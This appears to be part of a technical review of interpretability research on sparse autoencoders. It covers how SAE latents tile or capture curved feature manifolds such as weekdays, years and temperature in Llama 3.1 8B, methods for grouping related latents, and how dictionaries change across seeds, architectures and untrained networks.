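Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found that the pattern extends only partly to other ordered quantities. In Gemma 2 2B, 15 of the 20 latents that varied most with the depth of nested brackets favoured particular depths. Bassi and Tomar describe the average activations for bracket depth as a one-dimensional curve, but the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, so much of the curve may just reflect the difference between depth 0 and the rest.

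Bassi and Tomar found no orderly family of latents for the size of numbers in text. They stress that none of the top 20 latents rose or fell steadily with size, but latents that tile a curve wouldn't do so either, since each fires most in the middle of its range. The erratic firing profiles are better evidence against tiling. Replacing the main components for each quantity made it much harder for a classifier to read the quantity from the activations, but they did not test whether the models' predictions changed.

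## Days, years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

The latents that tile line position in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap, so two of the ten are active for most character counts. Other latents might overlap far more, or hardly at all. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of 2026 research at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. The researchers looked for all three in artificial data and then in Llama 3.1 8B.

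### Capture, shattering and dilution

The definitions depend on k, the number of dimensions a manifold spans. This can be more than the number of values needed to specify a point on it. For example, one number, the angle, specifies a point on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. One number also specifies a point on a helix, which spans three.

In capture, a group of at most k latents reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, many latents each fire on a small region of their own. In dilution, many latents fire on wide, overlapping regions, and no group of k latents is enough. Here is what each could look like on a circle:

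| | Latents | Range of each latent | Active at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Whole circle | 2 |
| Shattering | 24 | 15° | 1 |
| Dilution | 24 | 90° | 6 |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. All three can give a low reconstruction error, so the error alone can't tell them apart.

An ordinary SAE can rarely match the first row exactly, because its strengths can't be negative, so two latents can reach only the points between their two directions. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents on a single circle, and it got around this limit by learning a constant offset that let both latents fire at every point. With ten latents, the offset was close to zero and the directions spread around the circle.

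The offset trick works only if the circle is always present, because the SAE adds the same offset to every input. If the circle is centred on the origin and present in only some inputs, the SAE needs at least three latents. A limit of k + 1 would therefore suit ordinary SAEs better than a limit of k.

### When good reconstruction implies capture

The team proved that an SAE captures a manifold if it meets these conditions:

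1. The manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, which may be shifted away from the origin.
2. The dictionary contains k latents whose decoder directions span exactly that subspace.
3. Every cosine between two decoder directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2k − 1).
4. A procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit computes the strengths, instead of the trained encoder. It picks latents one at a time and refits all the strengths after each choice.
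5. The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a small distance ε.

The k latents can then reconstruct every point on their own, with an error of at most a constant times ε.

The proof compares the SAE's description of a point, which may use any latents, with one that uses only the k latents. Both give nearly the same vector, so their difference is close to zero. A combination of a few nearly perpendicular directions can be close to zero only if its coefficients are small. The SAE therefore gives the other latents only small coefficients, and dropping them changes little.

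The second condition assumes that training has found suitable latents, which is much of what we would like to know. The third is also demanding, because the cosines must stay below 0.33 for a circle and 0.20 for a helix, and a single pair of near-copies anywhere in the dictionary breaks the condition. In the Mistral dictionary that Engels and colleagues searched, at least 2,700 pairs had a cosine above 0.5.

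The theorem also excludes the simplest ways for an ordinary SAE to cover a circle. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down include opposite pairs, which have a cosine of −1, and three evenly spaced latents have pairwise cosines of −0.5. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids the problem because it allows negative strengths. The theorem is therefore better read as showing that capture is possible than as a prediction about trained SAEs.

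### A test with 48 known manifolds

To see what training does, the team built artificial data from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each type, varying measurements such as radius, for a total of 48 manifolds. They centred the manifolds, scaled them to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

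They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and limits of 3 to 25 active latents. To test whether an SAE had captured a manifold, they selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose decoder direction explained the most remaining variation. They then reconstructed the manifold's contribution from the selected latents alone and compared it with the true contribution. An SAE that has captured a helix should reconstruct it well with three latents.

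Capture was best at an intermediate limit on active latents. Lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution. The eight types span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four manifolds need about ten active latents, which gives a rough estimate of the best limit. This estimate fits another result from the experiment, that groups of related latents were clearest at limits of about 8 to 16.

Allowing more active latents therefore does not guarantee capture. An SAE allowed too few has to approximate each point with one or two nearby directions, while one allowed too many can use the extra latents to describe the same region redundantly. In a language model, the number of features present probably varies from token to token, so no single limit would suit every token.

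The 512 latents also show how strict the theorem is. The closest pair among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.4, which is too high for any manifold that spans two or more dimensions. An SAE could learn directions that are more evenly spread than random ones, but the theorem doesn't establish that training will do this.

### Nine quantities in Llama

For Llama 3.1 8B, the team wrote prompts that varied one main quantity and recorded the layer-19 activation at the last token. The table shows four of the nine quantities and omits age, geographical location, formality, sentence length and political bias.

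| Quantity | Prompts | Shape of the activations | What individual latents respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 420 | Circle | Particular days |
| Year | 199 | Helix | The final digit or the decade |
| Colour | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) | Mixed ranges of hues |
| Temperature | 150 | Line | Regions such as the cold end or the hot end |

The team trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens from the Pile. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The target was 64, 128 or 256 active latents for all but the L1 SAEs, whose sparsity is set by the penalty. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

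They then selected latents for each quantity as they had in the artificial data. Averaged over quantities and SAE types, the reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions spanned by the manifold. The team concluded that all the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

An average can hide exceptions. The Llama test is also harder to interpret than the artificial one, where the researchers knew exactly what each manifold contributed to an activation. In Llama, a prompt about a temperature of 20°F may also activate features for the number 20, for winter or for ice. If these features vary with the temperature, they look like part of the temperature manifold, and the SAE needs latents for them too. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day. Some of the extra latents may therefore represent other features rather than redundantly describe the same one.

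These cases can be hard to tell apart, as the results for years show. Most of the SAEs had some latents that fire on years with the same final digit and others that carry information about the decade. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into two tokens, "198" and "7", and the activation is taken at the last token, which contains only the final digit. A latent that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 may therefore just be responding to "7".

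Such a latent covers separate parts of the timeline rather than the single stretch a tile would cover. If one turn of the helix spans ten years, the latent marks an angle that recurs on every turn, while a decade latent marks a distance along the helix. A year would then combine an angle and a distance, much as the weekday group that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2 small combines one latent for the day with another that indicates a missing space.

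Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as seven separate states with little between them. A dictionary with one latent per day would match these divisions, but it can't count as capture because it uses more latents than the circle has dimensions. An SAE that used two coordinates instead would obscure the divisions.

The boundaries between the days depended partly on the type of SAE. The team sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the weekday activations and recorded which latent fired most strongly at each. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. This fits Hindupur and colleagues' argument that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. But many of the sampled points lie where the model's activations may never fall, so these differences need not affect how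 the SAEs behave on real text.

Temperature is the clearest case of a continuous quantity. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the line, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Goodfire argues that each label can be accurate for its own region without describing the whole line. A reader who saw only the two labels might reasonably conclude that Llama has separate features for cold and heat.

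### Whether the SAE causes the fragmentation

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) attribute the fragmentation to the SAE. They argue that when few latents can be active, an SAE does best to tile each manifold instead of using several latents to represent every point.

This explains shattering well, but it is less convincing for dilution, which appeared in the artificial data when the SAE had more active latents than it needed.

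Fel and colleagues propose block-sparse featurizers, which, like SASA, count sparsity by groups of directions. In these featurizers, a direction's strength can be negative. On similar artificial data, the best-matching group explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun compare one group of g directions with the SAE's best g latents. That may still be too few latents, because if their strengths couldn't be negative, g of them could not cover a g-dimensional manifold centred on the origin. Allowing 2g latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis, would be fairer.

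Fel and colleagues also studied a well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1, where individual SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. A single 16-dimensional group stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed them as one connected shape. They call the many separate latents "an artifact of the featurizer". But some of InceptionV1's own neurons also respond to narrow ranges of orientation, so the division is partly present in the network, even if the SAE divides the orientations more finely.

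### Couplings between latents

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, researchers need a way to find which latents belong together. Latents in the same group should affect one another's firing, but latents that don't share a manifold can do this too. Two latents may also fire together only because both depend on a third. The Goodfire team tried to separate direct links from indirect ones with an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets.

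The method begins by discarding the strengths. For each input, sᵢ is 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model then gives every possible pattern of firing a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j tend to fire together, given all the other latents. It is zero exactly when i and j are independent given the rest.

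Calculating these probabilities directly would mean adding up every possible pattern, so the team fitted the model by predicting each latent from all the others. The prediction has a simple form:

log-odds that latent i fires = 2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

When latent j switches from silent to firing, sⱼ rises by 2 and the log-odds that latent i fires rise by 4Jᵢⱼ. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by e², or about 7, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same amount.

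Suppose latent C fires on 10% of tokens. Latents A and B each fire on 80% of the tokens where C fires and on 1% of the others, and have no other connection. A and B often fire together, with a phi coefficient of 0.69, but their coupling is zero because C explains their correlation.

The correction works only if the dictionary has a latent like C. If C were a topic that no latent represented, A and B would have a coupling of about 1.1, and either one firing would multiply the odds of the other firing by about 90. Two latents that are common in computer code could still look directly linked if the remaining latents didn't fully indicate that the text was code.

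Accounting for other latents also makes it easier to detect when two latents exclude each other. Suppose 1% of tokens are days of the week, and each of seven latents fires on one day. If the Monday and Tuesday latents were unrelated, they would fire together about twice in a million tokens, so never seeing them together is only weak evidence of exclusion. Suppose another latent fires on all seven days. Among the 10,000 tokens per million where it fires, we would expect the Monday and Tuesday latents to fire together on about 200. Finding none is strong evidence of exclusion, and the coupling between the two latents is negative.

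The signs of the couplings within a group should indicate how the SAE represents the manifold:

| | Size of the group | Couplings | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | Positive, because the latents fire together | Near 1 |
| Shattering | Much larger than k | Negative, because the latents exclude each other | Near −1 |
| Dilution | Much larger than k | Positive where ranges overlap, negative elsewhere | Near 0 |

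The average sign counts each positive coupling as 1 and each negative one as −1. Suppose latents with overlapping ranges have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones. The average sign would be −0.13 for the 24 wide tiles in the circle example, which is clearly dilution. It would be −0.6 for ten latents in a row that overlap only with their immediate neighbours, roughly as in Haiku. Whether that counts as shattering depends on the cut-off, which the definition does not specify.

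The mathematics behind the couplings also assumes that every pattern of firing is possible. A TopK SAE violates this assumption because it fixes the number of active latents for each input, so the state of any one latent can be worked out from the states of the rest. The team's search of Llama used a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the total across a batch, so the assumption is more reasonable there.

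### Five ways to find a group

To compare the Ising model with simpler measures, the team took three latents each for colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high values within each set of three and low values between sets. The team compared five:

| Measure | What it compares | Recovered the three groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Directions | No |
| Pearson correlation | Firing strengths | No |
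| Pointwise mutual information | Firing together, relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one latent fires when another does | Yes |
| Ising coupling | Firing, after accounting for other latents | Yes |

There are 280 ways to divide nine latents into three groups of three, so a measure is unlikely to separate them by luck. But nine latents from three very different subjects are an easy test. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has many related subjects and many latents that belong to no group.

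The test also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much easier to compute. The Ising model might do better on a full dictionary, where latents that fire almost everywhere have high co-activation with everything, because it can attribute their firing to the field rather than to couplings.

Because conditional co-activation succeeds, the three latents for each quantity must overlap to some extent, which fits dilution better than shattering. If they divided the quantity into separate regions, they would never fire together, and the measure would be zero within each group.

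The poor result for cosine similarity seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues, who found weekday circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by clustering decoder directions. They expected this to work because an SAE with enough latents should tile a circle, with neighbouring latents having similar directions.

The Goodfire team argues that latents on the same manifold need not have similar directions. The latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, and latents that tile neighbouring regions may also point in different directions. The claim about tiling holds only for coarse tiles. When four latents are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a cosine of 0 with its neighbours, but with 24 latents the cosine rises to 0.97.

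The two results are compatible because the methods use cosine differently. Engels and colleagues needed only a chain of similar neighbours to join all seven weekday latents. A test with only Monday, Wednesday and Friday would remove the intermediate links. Even if the seven latents formed a regular ring, the cosine would be −0.22 for Monday and Wednesday and for Wednesday and Friday, and −0.90 for Monday and Friday, so cosine would fail to group the three.

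The selection of the three latents may have made this worse. The selection procedure removes the part of the activations along each chosen direction before picking the next latent. A latent that closely resembles an earlier choice then has little left to explain, so the procedure tends to pick latents with dissimilar directions. That is reasonable for testing how few latents can cover a manifold, but it puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would include every latent that responds to each quantity.

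Clustering by cosine has its own weaknesses. Engels and colleagues varied the similarity threshold for linking latents in Mistral and checked whether the weekday cluster survived. When the threshold was too low, nearly all the latents merged into one cluster, and when it was too high, the weekday latents separated. The cluster survived over a fairly wide range between these extremes, but they could check this only because they already knew which cluster to look for. They suggested linking latents by their cosine or Jaccard similarity, whichever is higher. This would help link latents that fire together but point in different directions, but it would still miss dissimilar latents that exclude each other, which a negative coupling could reveal.

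### Searching without a list of concepts

The team then applied the Ising model to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, an average of 64 of them active per token. This dictionary has about 537 million possible couplings. They used a community-detection algorithm to group latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. They ran PCA on each group's firing strengths and looked for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, a sign that the group occupies only a few dimensions.

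The search recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine quantities the team had studied with prompts. It also found a group the team had not been looking for, which they interpreted as epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing. Position within this group seems to reflect how large or imprecise a measurement error is.

This is the most interesting result of the search because nobody chose the concept in advance. The evidence is weak, though, because sentences about measurement error can differ in subject, technical vocabulary and the numbers they contain as well as in the size of the error. Researchers could test the interpretation by changing only the size of the error in otherwise identical sentences and checking whether the latents fire in turn. They could then move the activation along the proposed curve and check whether Llama's output describes the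 measurement as more or less precise.

The PCA check also isn't very strict. A group of three latents can't span more than three dimensions, and one latent that fires much more strongly than the rest can produce a sharp drop in variance by itself. Running the check on random groups with the same sizes and firing strengths would show how often a group passes by chance.

The team warns that recovering manifolds from a finished SAE is possible but unreliable, and calls it "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several things blur the couplings, and the quality of the tiling limits the quality of the groups. Capture and shattering should both give well-defined groups, since their couplings mostly have the same sign. Dilution mixes positive and negative couplings and gives much less distinct groups, so the method is weakest in the regime where the team places Llama's SAEs. Goodfire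 also doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing architectures to find manifolds directly.

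## What changes with a new seed, a new architecture or a random network

Almost every pattern described so far comes from a dictionary that researchers trained only once. To separate the language model's structure from the SAE's, they can change one part of the setup and check which patterns remain. They can retrain the SAE from a different random seed, change its architecture, remove part of the activations, or replace the language model with an untrained one.

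### Matching latents between seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers had to pair them up before comparing two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

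By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The Pythia matches fell into two groups, with an average cosine of 0.72 when the two runs agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. Even 0.33 is about twice the cosine expected for the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, so the poorly matched latents are still somewhat related.

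Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each dictionary, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight. Some latents therefore appear in nearly every run and others in only one.

Latents without a close match in the other SAE aren't all noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its firing from that description with 87% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, latents shared by more seeds were easier to interpret.

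Longer training raised the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents lowered it. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement.

The problem is worse for relations between latents. If 30% of latents have a counterpart and the matches are independent, only 9% of pairs have counterparts for both members. This figure would change if neighbours tend to match or fail together, but Paulo and Belrose compared latents one at a time and did not test whether neighbourhoods survive.

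Dictionaries can also agree because they share a seed. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, their public collection for Gemma 2. Similarities between its dictionaries for different layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

### Rebuilding one dictionary from another

Several latents in one dictionary might together do the work of one latent in another. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with attribution graphs, which record how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. At a given token, the graph is the matrix

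W = EJD

D contains the decoder directions of the earlier SAE, and E contains the encoder vectors of the later one. J is the best linear approximation to what the model does between the two layers. Because W consists of relations between latents, the experiment tests whether those relations persist when the seed changes.

Li trained SAEs from six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions. For each pair of seeds, A and B, Li approximated every decoder direction and encoder vector of A by a nonnegative weighted sum of B's. If the sums were exact, they would convert B's graph into A's. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared size of A's graph, so a perfect conversion would score 1 and an empty graph would score 0.

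| Most vectors of B allowed in each sum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Combinations clearly do better than single latents. One possible reason is that a group of latents covers the same subspace under each seed but divides it differently. Tiling would allow this, since the boundaries between tiles can be arbitrary.

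The results only partly fit that explanation. Each doubling of the number of latents from B raised the score by 0.05 to 0.09. If each group covered a small subspace, a few latents should be enough, and the score would level off early. Even with 32 vectors, 29% of A's decoder directions and 76% of its encoder vectors had a cosine below 0.9 with their best approximation.

Some of the gain must come from the flexibility of the fit, because Li still got a score of 0.13 after randomly rotating B's dictionary. The rotation preserves the angles between B's directions but breaks any correspondence with A. This control may be too weak, because activations vary much more along some axes than others. If both SAEs' directions are biased towards those axes, each dictionary will approximate the other better than a rotated one would. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be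 a stricter control.

Short training could also explain some of the disagreement. The share of latents with a near-copy in another seed's dictionary (a cosine above 0.9) grew during training and reached 20% by the end, after 200 million activations. The public SAEs for the same layers were trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The order of the training data can also change the dictionary. Two of Li's SAEs started from identical weights but saw the data in different orders, and by the end of training only 30% of their latents had a near-copy.

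When several latents of SAE B replace one latent of SAE A, their directions could help explain why. If they point in similar directions, the two SAEs may have divided the same region differently. If they are perpendicular to each other, A may have learned "red triangle" where B learned "red" and "triangle".

Karl Li also found that the seeds differ in which latents fire. The score for the part of A's graph that involves only latents active at a token was 0.85 when all of B's latents could contribute and 0.47 when only its active ones could. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive latents that were closest to firing recovered 73% of the drop. Li's SAEs allow only 32 active latents per token, so a tiny difference in strength can decide whether a latent fires. Co-occurrence counts could change between seeds for the same reason.

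### Frequent latents and opposite pairs

Many SAEs have dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. These look like failures of sparsity, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE training creates them.

Researchers trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the retrained SAE still learned many dense ones. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

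So whether SAE training produces dense latents depends on what the activations contain. However, the dense subspace probably holds far more of the activations' variance than the control subspace of rarer latents, so deleting a subspace with the same dimension and variance as the dense one would be a fairer comparison. Variance is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that the team examined, only one pair of dense latents lay close to the axis along which the activations vary most, and the others did not lie mainly along the top five axes.

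Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the team gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where w is an encoder vector and d a decoder direction. If both cosines are near −1, the score is near 1. Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but the team found no such pairs. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

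A pair like this probably represents one quantity that varies along a line in the activations and can be positive or negative. An SAE's latent strengths cannot be negative, so the SAE splits the line into two latents, one for each direction.

Opposite pairs also show that the phi coefficient can detect exclusion between common latents, though it barely does so between rare ones. If each latent in a pair fires on 40% of tokens and the two never fire together, their phi coefficient is −0.67.

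The model seems to use some of these lines. Removing the direction of one pair in layer 25 made the model's next-token predictions less uncertain. Dense latents in early layers track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the features in it. When the model's own directions are all active most of the time, sparsity does little to favour them over mixtures of them, which reconstruct the activations equally well.

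### What different encoders can detect

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on Hindupur and colleagues to summarise what three SAE designs assume about how concepts are arranged. ReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else, and TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle. SpADE, a newer design that compares an activation's distance to a set of stored points, can handle more irregular shapes.

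Suppose activations along one direction have length 0 when a property is absent, 1 when it is mild and 3 when it is intense. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a boundary, so if it fires at 1, it must also fire at 0 or 3. In a TopK SAE without constants in its encoder, tripling an activation triples every latent's score, so the ranking stays the same and the same latents fire at 1 and 3. SpADE can store a point at each length and distinguish all three. If the mild form of the property were a separate concept, only SpADE could give it its own latent.

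Designs that look similar can also give very different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered only three with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The BatchTopK SAE still explained about 67% of the variance.

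When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four mainly found the most common ones. So if a rare latent appears in one dictionary but not in another, it may match a real feature that the other SAE missed.

In the GPT-2 comparison, L1 SAEs trained with different seeds agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. This doesn't settle which design is right, because several runs could share the same error. If the L1 penalty favours a "red triangle" latent, we should expect that latent in most L1 runs.

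### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A structure that also appears in an untrained language model must come from the text, the network's design or the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for several kinds of randomised network. In one version, the team replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, it kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, it gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeats of the same token had different vectors.

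A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens made each latent fire. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model.

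This may happen, the team suggests, because a random network preserves sparse structure in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. In this way, a random network would preserve much of the information about which tokens it received.

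Latents in trained and random networks do respond to different things. The team measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents mostly stayed limited to one or a few tokens.

None of these measurements compares latents with each other, so they don't show whether neighbourhoods or co-occurrence would look different in an untrained network. Broad co-occurrence groups should largely remain, because even if each latent fired on only one token, the latents for tokens of computer code would still fire in the same documents.

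Neighbourhoods are harder to predict. With random embeddings, "Monday" and "Tuesday" start out with unrelated directions. But even random attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so a latent's decoder direction could include the average context of its token, and latents for code tokens might point in slightly similar directions. An untrained network could therefore show a weak version of the link Li and colleagues found in Gemma between latents firing together and pointing in similar directions. Their comparisons with shuffled labels and random directions don't rule this out, but repeating their test on a randomised Gemma would test for it directly.

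Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the language model intact and randomising part of the SAE. With 160 active latents, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. A version with a fixed random decoder explained 58%, and one with a fixed random encoder explained 60%. In another test, a classifier identified a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, from the single best latent. It was 70% accurate with both a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and one with random decoder directions, while guessing would give 50%. Among 73,728 latents, a few are likely to match the property by chance.

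In an SAE with a fixed random decoder, the similarity between decoder directions cannot reflect anything the SAE learned about individual concepts. Good scores for single latents are therefore not evidence that a dictionary's neighbourhoods are meaningful.

The SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starts could still have learned meaningful neighbourhoods. That limit fixes 64% of each direction's squared length and leaves 36% free. If two latents with perpendicular starts used all of the free part to add the same direction, their cosine would be 0.36, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma 2 2B. Measuring the cosines between these SAEs' latents would show whether they learned such neighbourhoods.

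### Separate firing and separate effects

Latents that seem independent in the data may still interfere when researchers use them to change a model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues tested this with simple generated sentences of known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

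The SAEs did well on standard correlational measures of separation. Most latents tracked at most one concept, but each concept involved many latents. Classifiers kept improving until they could use at least ten latents. For most methods, concepts became harder to identify once the correlation between them in the training data exceeded 0.5.

To test effects, the team chose the latent with the largest estimated influence on each concept and set it to five times its maximum strength. Classifiers on the model's final layer then measured how each concept changed. The team defined two scores:

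selectivity = change in the target ÷ total change in other concepts

independence = change in a concept from its own latent ÷ total change in it from other concepts' latents

All changes count as positive, and both scores leave out other values of the same concept, since raising positive sentiment should lower negative sentiment.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
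|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the other concepts together changed four times as much as the target. Depending on the target, seven to nine values belong to other concepts, so each of these changed on average about half as much as the target. Some latents were much more selective than average. The scores were low even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so correlations in the data cannot be the main cause.

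The steering test does not isolate the SAE's part in this. Steering at five times a latent's maximum may push the activations outside their normal range, and the model itself may link concepts that the experimenters treated as separate. The experimenters chose latents by their estimated influence because earlier work had found that the latents that best detect a concept often aren't the ones that best control it. The correlational and steering scores may therefore come from different latents.

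When the researchers steered two latents at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted at least 93% of the variation in the result. They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces. However, if the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects of any two changes will add up, even if both changes are along the same direction. Additive effects are therefore weak evidence that the subspaces are separate. Comparing the latents' directions after the later layers transform them would be a more direct test.
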